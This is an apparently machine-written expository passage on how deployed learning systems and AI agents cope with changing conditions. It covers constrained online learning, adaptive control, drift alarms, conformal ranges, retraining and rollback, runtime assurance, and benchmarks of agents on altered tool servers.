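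In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that a learner that only has to meet a constraint on average still cannot always do as well as it could have with hindsight. Their example is a small game, adapted here to the vans. Each day is lenient or strict, and the agent chooses a bold or a cautious plan without knowing which kind of day it is. The bold plan always earns 1, but it stays one unit under the emissions allowance on a lenient day and exceeds it by one unit on a strict day. The cautious plan always stays one unit under the allowance, but it earns 0 on a lenient day and −1 on a strict day.

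If half the days turn out to be strict, the agent could have chosen the bold plan every day, earned 1 a day and used exactly its emissions allowance. An opponent who decides which days are strict can prevent the agent from matching this. The opponent keeps the days strict until the agent has been bold on at most three-quarters of all days so far, which must eventually happen if the agent is to stay within its allowance. The opponent then makes an equal number of days lenient. Half the days have now been strict, so being bold every day would have earned 1 a day, but the agent has averaged at most 7/8. The opponent can repeat this forever. During a strict spell, the agent cannot know whether enough lenient days will follow to offset its excess emissions. When half the days are strict, the most that any learner can guarantee is an average of 1/2.

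This result led later researchers to adopt an easier benchmark, a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round, according to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025). *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) presents an algorithm with regret of order √T against that benchmark and total violation of order √T·log T. The algorithm keeps a running total of its violations. In each round it takes a small step that reduces a weighted sum of the loss and the violation, and the weight on the violation rises exponentially with that total.

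These orders of growth are of little use for short runs. Suppose any two available actions are at most one unit apart, and neither the loss nor the constraint changes by more than one unit over that distance. Over 1,000 rounds, Sinha and Vaze's bounds are 65 for regret and 1,049 for total violation. But under these assumptions no learner could violate the constraint by more than 1,000 in total, so the second bound gives no information. Over a million rounds, the bound on violation is about 61,000, or 0.06 per round.

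Even then, the bound limits only the total violation. The learner could commit the largest possible violation in 61,000 separate rounds and still stay within the bound. That may be tolerable for an emissions allowance, but not for a pedestrian zone, where every entry can injure someone.

The benchmark is also limited because it includes only plans that are allowed every day. If the city closed the centre on odd days and the ring road on even days, and every route used one or the other, no route would be allowed every day and the result would not apply. If the only plan allowed every day were to leave the vans in the depot, the agent could match the benchmark without delivering anything.

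*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that, for actions described by two numbers, total violation can grow more slowly than √T while regret stays at that order. Researchers widely believed this was impossible. Total violation grows at most as T^(1/3), and in the same units as before it is at most 40 over 1,000 rounds. After each step, the learner moves to the nearest action that satisfies every constraint seen so far. Each violation therefore cuts some area or perimeter off the permitted region, which has only a limited amount of either. But because the learner never forgets a constraint, a road closed for one day stays off limits for good. This does no harm when the learner is compared with an action that is always allowed, but it would rule out usable roads in a city where restrictions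 come and go.

The way violations are counted matters a great deal when the learner cannot read the constraint exactly. Suppose a firm alternately leaves one unit of its allowance unused and overspends by one unit. After T days, its net overspend is zero and its largest net overspend over any stretch of days is 1, but its individual overspends add up to T/2. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows that a learner with noisy readings can keep the largest net overspend over any stretch to order √(T·log T), with regret of order √T. This guarantee is enough where a reserve, such as a battery, can cover a temporary shortfall.

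Aggarwal proves, however, that no method can keep both regret and the sum of single violations small relative to T if the learner doesn't know the distribution of the noise. A fixed limit read through a faulty meter can produce the same readings as a moving limit read correctly. A learner that holds back loses reward unnecessarily if the limit is fixed, but one that doesn't hold back breaks the limit at least half the time if it moves. The van firm that cannot tell slow traffic from broken clocks has much the same problem.

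A learner can be guaranteed never to violate a constraint, but only if the constraint changes slowly. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume that the constraint moves by at most a known amount δ per round, that some action always satisfies it with room to spare, and that the learner starts from an action known to be safe. The learner then stays at least δ inside the last constraint it saw. For example, if a bridge's weight limit changes by at most 100 kg a day, a firm that loads its vans to 100 kg below yesterday's limit will never break today's.

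Hamoud and colleagues point out that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee. The diesel ban is such a change, and the firm can comply from the first minute only because the city announces it beforehand.

### The cost of finding out

In the models above, every action gives the learner useful information, because the slope of the loss at that action indicates which way to move. A driver choosing between roads gets no such information, since driving on road A reveals nothing about road B.

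Suppose road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40 because of roadworks. The works will end at an unknown time, after 100 days on average, and B will then take 20 minutes. If an agent that normally uses A tries B every k days, each test before the works end wastes 10 minutes, or about 1,000/k minutes in total. After they end, the agent keeps using A for about k/2 days, which wastes another 5k minutes. The total loss is smallest, at about 141 minutes, when k = 14. Testing daily would waste about 1,000 minutes, while never testing would waste 10 minutes a day indefinitely once the works end. Even the best schedule loses some time, and it requires the agent to sometimes do what it believes to be worse.

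Losing ten minutes to a test is tolerable, but some tests could do serious harm. The hospital whose nurses call patients flagged by a model could learn whether those patients still need the calls only by withholding them from some patients, a few of whom might be seriously harmed. That risk is not acceptable merely because a testing schedule minimises average loss. Where errors do harm, operators need a way to learn about changes without trial and error, such as a roadworks notice, another firm's records or a simulation. Automatic change detectors help only if the change shows up in data that the system already collects.

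### When adapting makes things worse

A control system measures a machine's output and adjusts the machine's input to bring the output to a target. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own settings as it runs, for instance as an aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs relied on more knowledge of the machine's structure than engineers ever have.

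The schemes change each setting at a rate proportional to the current error multiplied by a signal from the machine. If the model of the machine is correct, the error fades and the adjustment stops. But suppose an error of 0.1 sin ωt persists and the signal also contains sin ωt. Their product, 0.1 sin² ωt, is never negative and averages 0.05. If the rate constant is 1, the setting climbs indefinitely, by 5 every 100 seconds.

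As the setting increases, the controller reacts more strongly. Every real machine has unmodelled dynamics, which are fast behaviours, such as vibration, that the model leaves out. At those frequencies the machine can respond so late that a correction pushes the wrong way. Once the controller amplifies the error enough, each correction makes the error larger, much as retraining did on the road with a = −1.5.

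Rohrs and colleagues argued that even a small persistent disturbance, such as the hum from mains electricity, can start this process. A disturbance does not affect the stability of an ordinary linear controller with fixed settings. Rohrs and colleagues supported their argument with simulations and concluded that the published algorithms would probably produce unstable systems if engineers used them as written. The concern was practical as well as theoretical, because an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive flight controller had crashed in 1967.

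One proposed remedy was to vary the machine's inputs enough to reveal its true behaviour, which engineers call sufficient excitation. Rohrs and colleagues warned that this may work only when the modelling error is extremely small. They added that the inputs must be rich in low frequencies in particular, because fast inputs also count as exciting by the usual measure but can cause the instability the remedy was meant to prevent.

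Other fixes worked better. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists a series of robustness modifications after Rohrs' example, followed by wide use in industry. One approach keeps the settings within a fixed range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a smooth version of this limit to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear machines that do not change over time and whose full state engineers can measure.

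In robust control, engineers avoid adaptation by choosing one fixed design that works acceptably across a stated range of conditions. On the forecast road, where a forecast of f minutes leads to an actual delay of 10 + a·f minutes, suppose the operator knows only that a lies between −1.5 and −0.5. A constant forecast of 5 minutes cannot oscillate, and it is wrong by at most 2.5 minutes. However, it is exactly right only when a is −1, and its error exceeds 2.5 minutes once a leaves the range.

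As a compromise, the operator can adapt in smaller steps. If the operator moves the forecast only halfway to each new observation, the forecasts for a = −1.5 start at 10, 2.5, 4.375 and 3.91, and eventually settle at the correct value of 4. Half steps converge for any a between −3 and 1, whereas full retraining converges only for a between −1 and 1. However, half steps also make the forecast slower to follow changes it did not cause.

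These calculations are possible because the road's reaction is a known equation with one unknown number. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe that control engineers' safety analysis depends on explicit equations, so it is hard to transfer to systems such as neural networks. Replacing the AI with a conventional system when it crosses a safety threshold is easier to apply widely, but it limits what the AI can do.

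### Models that adapt without retraining

Many current agents adapt without changing their parameters. A language model's context is the text it takes in before it acts, which may include its earlier actions and their results. A model doing in-context reinforcement learning uses this record to choose better actions while its parameters stay fixed. If the booking website rejects one date format, the agent can read the error message and try another.

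*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this approach for changing environments. When the task is fixed, a longer record usually provides more evidence about it. After a change, part of the record may be obsolete or misleading, and it may become useful again if the old conditions return. An agent whose notes describe 25 successful bookings on the old website and three failures on the new one has to infer that the three failures matter more. This is the same problem as choosing the averaging window w, except that nobody sets the value. The model weights old entries in a way that training has shaped but no designer has specified.

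The type of change also affects what the agent should discard. If the firm starts to value punctuality over saving fuel, old travel times remain valid but old judgements about which trips went well do not. If the website swaps the functions of two buttons, old records of which button to press become misleading, even though the goal is the same.

Since the parameters stay fixed, an operator can undo whatever the agent has learned in use by clearing its context. Clearing it every Δ rounds would copy the restart method of Besbes and colleagues, and their bound would apply if the model were known to have low static regret on convex losses. It is very uncertain whether language-model agents meet that condition. Run and Ding list a theory of finite, stale or conflicting context among the field's open problems.

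Run and Ding also argue that a good average score, or success on unfamiliar tasks, does not show that a model adapts to change. An agent that completes 950 of 1,000 bookings may have failed all 50 that it attempted after a website update. They recommend measuring an agent's dynamic regret, how quickly it recovers after a change, and how far outdated entries in its context mislead it.

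## Methods for noticing change, updating and falling back

The best averaging window and restart schedule depend on how fast conditions change, which operators rarely know in advance. In practice, operators watch for signs of change and then decide whether to update the system, restrict it or hand its work to a simpler system.

### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

Suppose a delivery firm's model predicts which deliveries will be late and is wrong 5% of the time, and the firm wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 8%. An ordinary statistical test set to a 1% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the firm fixes the sample size beforehand and runs the test once. If the firm repeats the test every morning, it risks another false alarm each time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated repeated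 checking with an ordinary test set to a 10% false-alarm rate, and the actual rate soon passed 10%.

A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running score. In the classic version, published by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, the score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long the game lasts. The firm can therefore check the score after every delivery and raise an alarm if it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

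If the error rate has risen to 8%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0081 per outcome on average, so it takes about 570 outcomes to reach the required ln(100), or about 4.61. A firm that learns ten outcomes a day would wait about 57 days. A test designed to detect a rise to 15% would need only about 66 outcomes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds more generally that the expected delay shrinks as the harm from the shift grows.

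The figure of 57 days assumes that the test starts when the error rate rises. The score shrinks while the model works well, and after a good year it is so small that the alarm would take about another year to sound once the error rate rose. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard fix, which is to start a new test at every outcome and sound the alarm when any test reaches its limit. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average time before a false alarm. A limit of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 outcomes, or ten days. To guarantee ten years, the firm would have to raise the limit to 36,500, and it would then need about 1,300 outcomes, or 130 days, to notice the rise to 8%.

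Wald's test also requires the firm to know both error rates, which Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test does not. Their test calculates an upper limit on the model's error before deployment and a lower limit on its average error since. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance, which lets the operator ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving the digit within the image, which hardly affects how easily people can read it, was the only distortion that consistently made the network much less accurate.

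### Alarms that do not wait for outcomes

An alarm that monitors only inputs can sound the same day, but it can also sound when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from a single unchanging dataset and ran five common detectors on them. One was the population stability index, popular in credit scoring, which sorts an input's values into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two days on average with 200. Chance explains the difference, because with ten bins the index for an unchanged input averages about 9 divided by the number of cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, so when 14 inputs are checked, at least one will almost always exceed the threshold. Another detector never raised a false alarm, but it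 also missed nearly all the shifts that Singh introduced.

Real shifts can also be harmless. Dasari (2026) found in *When to Retrain* that 190 of 428 inputs shifted between the first and second halves of a set of 590,000 transactions used for fraud detection, without any consistent loss of accuracy.

Inputs alone also cannot reveal concept drift while their distribution stays the same. In the tests in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept drift did not change any measure computed without outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the risk that fraudsters will exploit this blind spot by changing their methods while keeping their transactions ordinary-looking.

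Alarms on errors can fire when only the inputs have shifted, for example because the vans have taken on harder trips, and the operator may then discard old data that are still good. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) combines one statistic for changed inputs with another for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, so that each alarm indicates which kind of change occurred. The method made no mistakes in 40 test runs, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 9%.

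An operator who can obtain a few true outcomes can combine them with predicted ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the correct answers for many cases, then use a few true answers to measure and remove the bias in those predictions. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is. In a test on a question-answering model, the average error crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on the roughly 530 steps taken by a monitor that used only the true answers. In a test on images, a monitor with no true answers never raised an alarm.

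### Ranges that widen after mistakes

A system can report how uncertain it is and adjust that report as it runs, without waiting for an alarm. Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range. For example, if 90% of a model's recent travel-time errors were under six minutes, the range is the forecast plus or minus six minutes. This range will contain the true travel time for about 90% of new trips if they resemble the old ones, but they may not if conditions change.

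Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses that the operator will accept, such as 0.1, and let αₜ be the value used to set the range at step t. The rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With their step size, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

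The value of αₜ cannot wander far. Below 0 the range is infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Above 1 the range is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Adding up T updates gives

misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₌ᴛ₊₁)/γ.

If α₁ = 0.1, the last term is at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, so there can be at most 121 misses in 1,000 predictions and 1,021 in 10,000. The bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if drivers react to the forecasts or an opponent chooses the outcomes.

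But the extra misses can all come at once. If a storm slows the whole city, a range that starts from αₜ = 0.1 can miss 23 times in a row before it becomes infinitely wide and therefore useless for planning. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, show that a method can hit the long-run target exactly by giving only infinite and empty ranges. For example, a forecaster could predict "any time" on nine days out of ten and give an empty range on the tenth.

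A good average also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the trips that matter most. If a tenth of a firm's trips carry chilled food, the ranges could miss on every one of those trips and still be right 90% of the time overall. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share-price volatility, and its ranges were right close to 90% of the time even through the 2008 financial crisis, when those from a version with fixed α were not. However, they measured this over two-year windows, so a very bad week can go unnoticed.

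*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee a given probability that a single finite range will contain the outcome without some assumption about how conditions change. Conditions may shift just after the range is issued and put the outcome outside it. Fang's alternative keeps the average probability of a miss below the target at all times, with high confidence. Any such method has to start with ranges wide enough that one later, certain miss won't push the average above the target. With a 10% target, at least the first nine ranges must normally be infinite.

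### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Operators can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a trigger, such as an error rate above some threshold. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs, giving each policy a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The drift detector used, ADWIN, detects differences in error rates between older and newer data. On artificial data, models that stayed fixed between retrainings had the following average accuracy after the change:

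| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | Drift detector | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The triggers did worse because they used their budgets badly. Error thresholds used about two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs on random noise before conditions changed. The drift detector used less than a third of its budget under gradual change, because errors rose too slowly to set it off. Triggers did better when conditions kept switching back and forth, though that advantage was not statistically significant. Schedules can also fail when updates take too long. When a schedule called for a new model every 500 steps but retraining and deployment took 520, the system skipped every other retraining.

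None of these choices mattered much when the model also made a small update after every case. But Dasari used a simple linear model that learned each outcome immediately, which a lender cannot do. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) covers delayed outcomes, and there a learned policy outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. A fixed schedule is a sensible default when retraining is scarce and nobody has tuned the trigger, but a good trigger can beat it.

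### How an update can cause a fault

Both policies assume that a newer model is better. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) counts the added risk of deploying a new model among the drawbacks of retraining, along with the computing it requires. A data fault, such as the vans' broken clocks, may set off an automatic trigger, which then retrains the model on the faulty data. Retraining can also increase a model's errors when people react strongly to its forecasts.

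Switching to a more accurate model can also cause problems. Suppose a firm phones customers whenever its model puts the chance of a late delivery above 80%. The old model was overconfident and often gave scores that high. Its replacement is better calibrated and rarely goes above 70%, so the calls stop. Testing the new model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the 80% threshold, which nobody updated.

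Firms that rent a language model face the same risk when the provider changes it. Version pinning means requesting one exact version, so that the model changes only when the firm has tested the next one. The firm can also pin its instructions, software libraries and tool descriptions. Pinning does not prevent changes outside the system, such as the booking website renaming a field. A firm that stays on one version for two years may also have to adapt to two years of changes at once when the provider withdraws that version.

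In a staged release, often called a canary release, the new model first handles a small share of cases. A firm might decide 1,000 claims a day and learn ten days later which decisions were wrong. Its new model errs 8% of the time instead of 5%, and the firm needs 570 outcomes to notice. If the new model handles every claim, it will have decided about 10,570 by then and made 317 extra errors. If it handles 5% of claims, it will have decided about 1,070 and made 32 extra errors. The staged release prevents errors mostly because the new model decides fewer claims while the firm waits for outcomes. If outcomes were immediate, either approach would lead to about 17 extra errors, and the firm would take longer to notice the problem with a staged release.

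A cautious rollout leads to more errors when the new model is better than the old one. If the old model's error rate has risen to 8% and the new one would bring it back to 5%, a three-week trial that leaves 95% of claims with the old model results in about 600 extra errors.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy that combines these measures. The system retrains the model only if it has detected drift, has enough recent outcomes, and has measured a loss of accuracy. If some of these conditions fail, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. Each new model goes through a two-stage trial, and if it does badly, the system rolls back to the previous version. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit expires.

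This policy sometimes did meaningfully worse than simpler ones, which the researchers had predicted would never happen. When the scoring penalized a retraining no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved results on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full policy beat scheduled retraining, triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to show the value of rollback, rollbacks occurred, but policies that just kept retraining scored higher. However, the scoring treated all errors as equally bad, so a trial earned no extra credit for preventing a rare disaster.

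Rollback also has limits that such a score doesn't measure. It restores the old model but not the old conditions, and the old model may be unable to read a new data format. Rollback can't undo actions the system has already taken, such as sending out a van or making a payment.

### Checks and limits at the moment of acting

Some protections work even if nobody has noticed a change. The simplest is to recheck an action's preconditions (the facts that must hold for it to make sense) just before taking it, as with the second look at the loading bay. To avoid a gap between checking and booking, the agent can ask the booking website to reserve the bay only if it is still free at the quoted price, so that the website checks and books in one step.

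Rechecking covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. An agent that confirms that a bay is free and the road is open will still send a diesel van into the centre if the list omits emissions rules. The agent also needs a live source, because a saved copy of yesterday's traffic notice won't show any changes made since.

Permissions that expire limit how long an agent can rely on outdated rules, even when nobody listed the change in advance. Suppose the firm authorises the agent to use certain routes for 30 days at a time. If a rule changes on a random day, the outdated permission lasts another 15 days on average and 30 at most. With one-day permissions, the average falls to half a day. The benefit disappears if software renews permissions without rechecking the rules. A permission can also expire partway through a job, so the agent needs a safe way to stop.

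An agent can also take the steps that are easiest to reverse first. For example, it can reserve a bay with free cancellation, confirm that the customer is in, and only then load the chilled food. If something has changed, the agent will probably find out before loading the food, while it can still cancel without a fee. But how easily a step can be reversed may also change, such as when the website starts charging for cancellations.

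Limits on the rate and size of actions cap the damage when every check fails. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds an hour of up to £50 each, and someone will notice a fault within eight hours, it can wrongly pay out at most £8,000. Ten agents with separate limits could pay out £80,000, so the firm also needs a shared limit. A firm that relies on the 57-day alarm to notice faults would need much lower limits. Tight limits also slow the response to a real emergency, when the firm may have good reason to refund hundreds of customers.

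### Runtime assurance

Engineers may not want to rely on the AI at all to prevent the most dangerous failures. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million uses without a failure, and the results hold only while conditions stay the same. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers cannot yet understand AI components well enough to make up for these limits of testing. They recommend surrounding such components with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

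Runtime assurance is one way to fall back safely. The AI runs the system while a monitor tracks how close the system is to danger. When it reaches a set boundary, a simple, verified controller takes over. The safety argument then rests on the monitor, the boundary and the simple controller, so it doesn't limit how complicated the AI can be.

Suppose a self-driving van travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its emergency controller takes half a second to act and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The van covers 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, so the controller must take over at least 35 metres from an obstacle. The designers' proof that this distance is enough assumes a dry road. If the controller takes over at 35 metres on a wet road, where the van can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the van hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h even though the controller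 works as designed.

Engineers could set the boundary for the worst road they expect. On ice, where the van can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the boundary would be 110 metres. A van using this boundary all year would brake for distant obstacles that the AI could easily have avoided. The van could instead measure its grip and adjust the boundary to match, but then its safety would depend on that measurement.

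Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guards for systems such as self-driving cars often need AI to perceive their surroundings, so a guard may miss the same obstacles as the main system. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss one in a million. But if, perhaps because of fog, the guard misses a tenth of the obstacles that the main system misses, both miss one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of guards, with simpler ones watching the more complex ones.

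The approach also needs a safe state to retreat to. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a failed train, which can halt. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a van that stops on a level crossing is worse off than one that keeps going. A software agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both databases and some in neither. States that may be safe for each vehicle can also cause harm in combination. If a lost data feed makes 50 vans pull over at once, for example, they can block the route for ambulances.

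### Human operators as the fallback

When no automatic fallback is good enough, the system can hand over to a person. Flehmig and colleagues propose a two-layer monitor for AI agents. The first layer flags unfamiliar inputs, and the second shows a human operator what the agent is doing internally, so the operator can decide whether to trigger a fallback. They add the second layer because the first cannot show whether the agent is failing on an unfamiliar input or adapting well to it. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test whether operators can make that judgement in time.

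Operators also need enough time for each case. Suppose one person supervises 20 vans, each van needs help once every eight hours on average, and each request takes about ten minutes. Requests arrive at 2.5 an hour, the operator can handle six, and under standard queueing assumptions a van waits about seven minutes. If a storm triples the requests to 7.5 an hour, the queue grows by 1.5 vans every hour until the storm ends. A firm that staffs for the average day will have too few operators when conditions change for every van at once.

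Supervisors' skill at planning routes is harder to measure. As the agent improves, they plan fewer routes themselves and receive only the requests it could not handle. After a year of always working with the agent, a supervisor may not know the new one-way streets, or may take an hour over a plan that used to take ten minutes. Regular drills can keep those skills current, but they require the firm to let people do some work by hand even when the agent would do it better.

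## Experiments that change an agent's tools and interfaces

A language model only produces text, so for an agent to act, the software around the model has to show it a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a short description and its parameters, which are the values the agent must or may supply. For example, to look up trains, the model writes a call that names a ticket tool, two cities and a date. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then writes another call or its answer. The agent plans its work from the tool descriptions, and the people who maintain a tool can change its description, the tool itself or both at any time.

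Researchers can measure how a change to an agent's tools or interface affects it by scoring the agent on a task, making the change, and scoring it on the same task again. If the task is still possible, a lower score means that the agent coped badly with the change, unless the drop is due to chance.

### How fast tools change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a net loss of 28% of the working servers. If a task depends on four working servers, and each independently has a 28% chance of failing within 12 weeks, all four will still work at the end only about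 a quarter of the time.

The researchers also traced 515 servers through 9,273 released versions. By the latest version, developers had changed 54.6% of the initial tools, modifying 32.5% and withdrawing 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten descriptions and new tools. Servers generally gained tools and parameters, and their descriptions grew longer. These figures come from public directories, so services that charge for access may differ. Liu and colleagues expect companies with dedicated maintainers to update their servers more often.

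When a server has changed but still responds, the agent may not notice that its usual approach no longer gives the same result. A server that has stopped working is easier to notice because it returns an error.

### The same tasks on altered servers

Liu and colleagues chose 123 servers with 1,272 tools for their experiment. A language model wrote the tasks, and the researchers kept 201 that passed checks that they were useful and could be solved on the original servers. On average, a task needs more than four tool calls, and the agent chooses from about 26 tools.

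Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrote the servers' code, making one alteration per round from a list of 11 kinds. Four kinds add, replace, remove or reorganise whole tools, four change parameters, and three change only descriptions. The researchers instructed the model to keep existing functions working, and each altered server had to pass tests. Twelve models attempted every task on the original servers, after three rounds of alterations and after five. Another language model scored how well they fulfilled each task, from 1 to 10. Eight of the 12 scored as follows:

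| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
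| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower when the tools changed. The top three had nearly equal scores on the unchanged tools, but Opus 4.6 dropped much less than the other two. A test on unchanged tools alone would not have revealed this difference. Judging by the variation Liu and colleagues report across five repeated evaluations, the drops for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are four to five times the typical random error. The drop for Opus 4.6 is less than twice that error and could be partly due to chance.

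Liu and colleagues say the weakest models' scores held steady because those models failed to carry out the expected steps even on the original servers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma initially scored almost as high as GPT-4o and its score didn't drop.

### Which alterations hurt

Adding a tool lowered scores by an average of 0.96 points across the three strongest models. Adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions lowered them by 0.90, and rewriting one tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, and scores rose slightly when a tool was replaced or parameters were removed. These figures are rough because most servers had undergone several alterations, and the researchers divided each server's change in score equally among its alterations. The model that rewrote the code also chose which alteration suited each server, so the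 alterations were not randomly assigned.

Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, but the agents did not become much worse at choosing tools or writing valid calls.

One task asks the agent to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. On the original server, the agent gave the ticket tool the two city names, received all the trains between the cities, and earned full marks. The altered server added a note to the description of the departure parameter that another tool can look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes first and searched only between one station in each city, so it missed the other trains and scored 5. According to the new description, the ticket tool still accepted names, so the agent could have searched as before.

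In a similar task, the ticket tool gained two optional parameters, a minimum and a maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, found no trains, and kept repeating faulty calls. Leaving both blank would have returned the same result as before the change.

A third case is harder to interpret. After a small change to the description of a tool that fetches web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a different web address to request the latest papers from a research site. The request failed, and the agent published a page of papers from 2023 instead. But the new description concerned the body of the request, not the address, and one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the agent might have chosen that address without the change.

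### Were the tasks tailored to the original servers?

Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones, Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47, and Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. The researchers take this as confirmation that the problem exists outside their simulation. However, all three models scored lower on the older versions, so the real updates coincided with better performance.

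A simple explanation is that agents do best on the versions the tasks were designed for. This could also explain part of the main result, since the researchers had screened the tasks on the original servers. But it doesn't easily explain why most scores kept falling between the third and fifth rounds, because neither altered version was used in the screening.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 extra components on the most altered servers. A memory of past workflows raised its score from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. Components for reflection and planning helped somewhat less. The researchers report no scores for these components on the original servers, where they might have helped just as much.

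### Tools that fail or change format

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-based group that counts robustness and consistency as two of four dimensions of reliability, got a more reassuring result for some kinds of change. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline help desk, after leaving out 24 that earlier work had found to contain errors.

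The format was changed by renaming fields from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM, and wrapping each response in an extra layer of data. Most models kept nearly all of their normal accuracy.

Most also scored close to the ceiling when tools failed, but automatic retries made that test easier than it sounds. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. The testing software then retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) still failed. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see at least one failure about 19% of the time.

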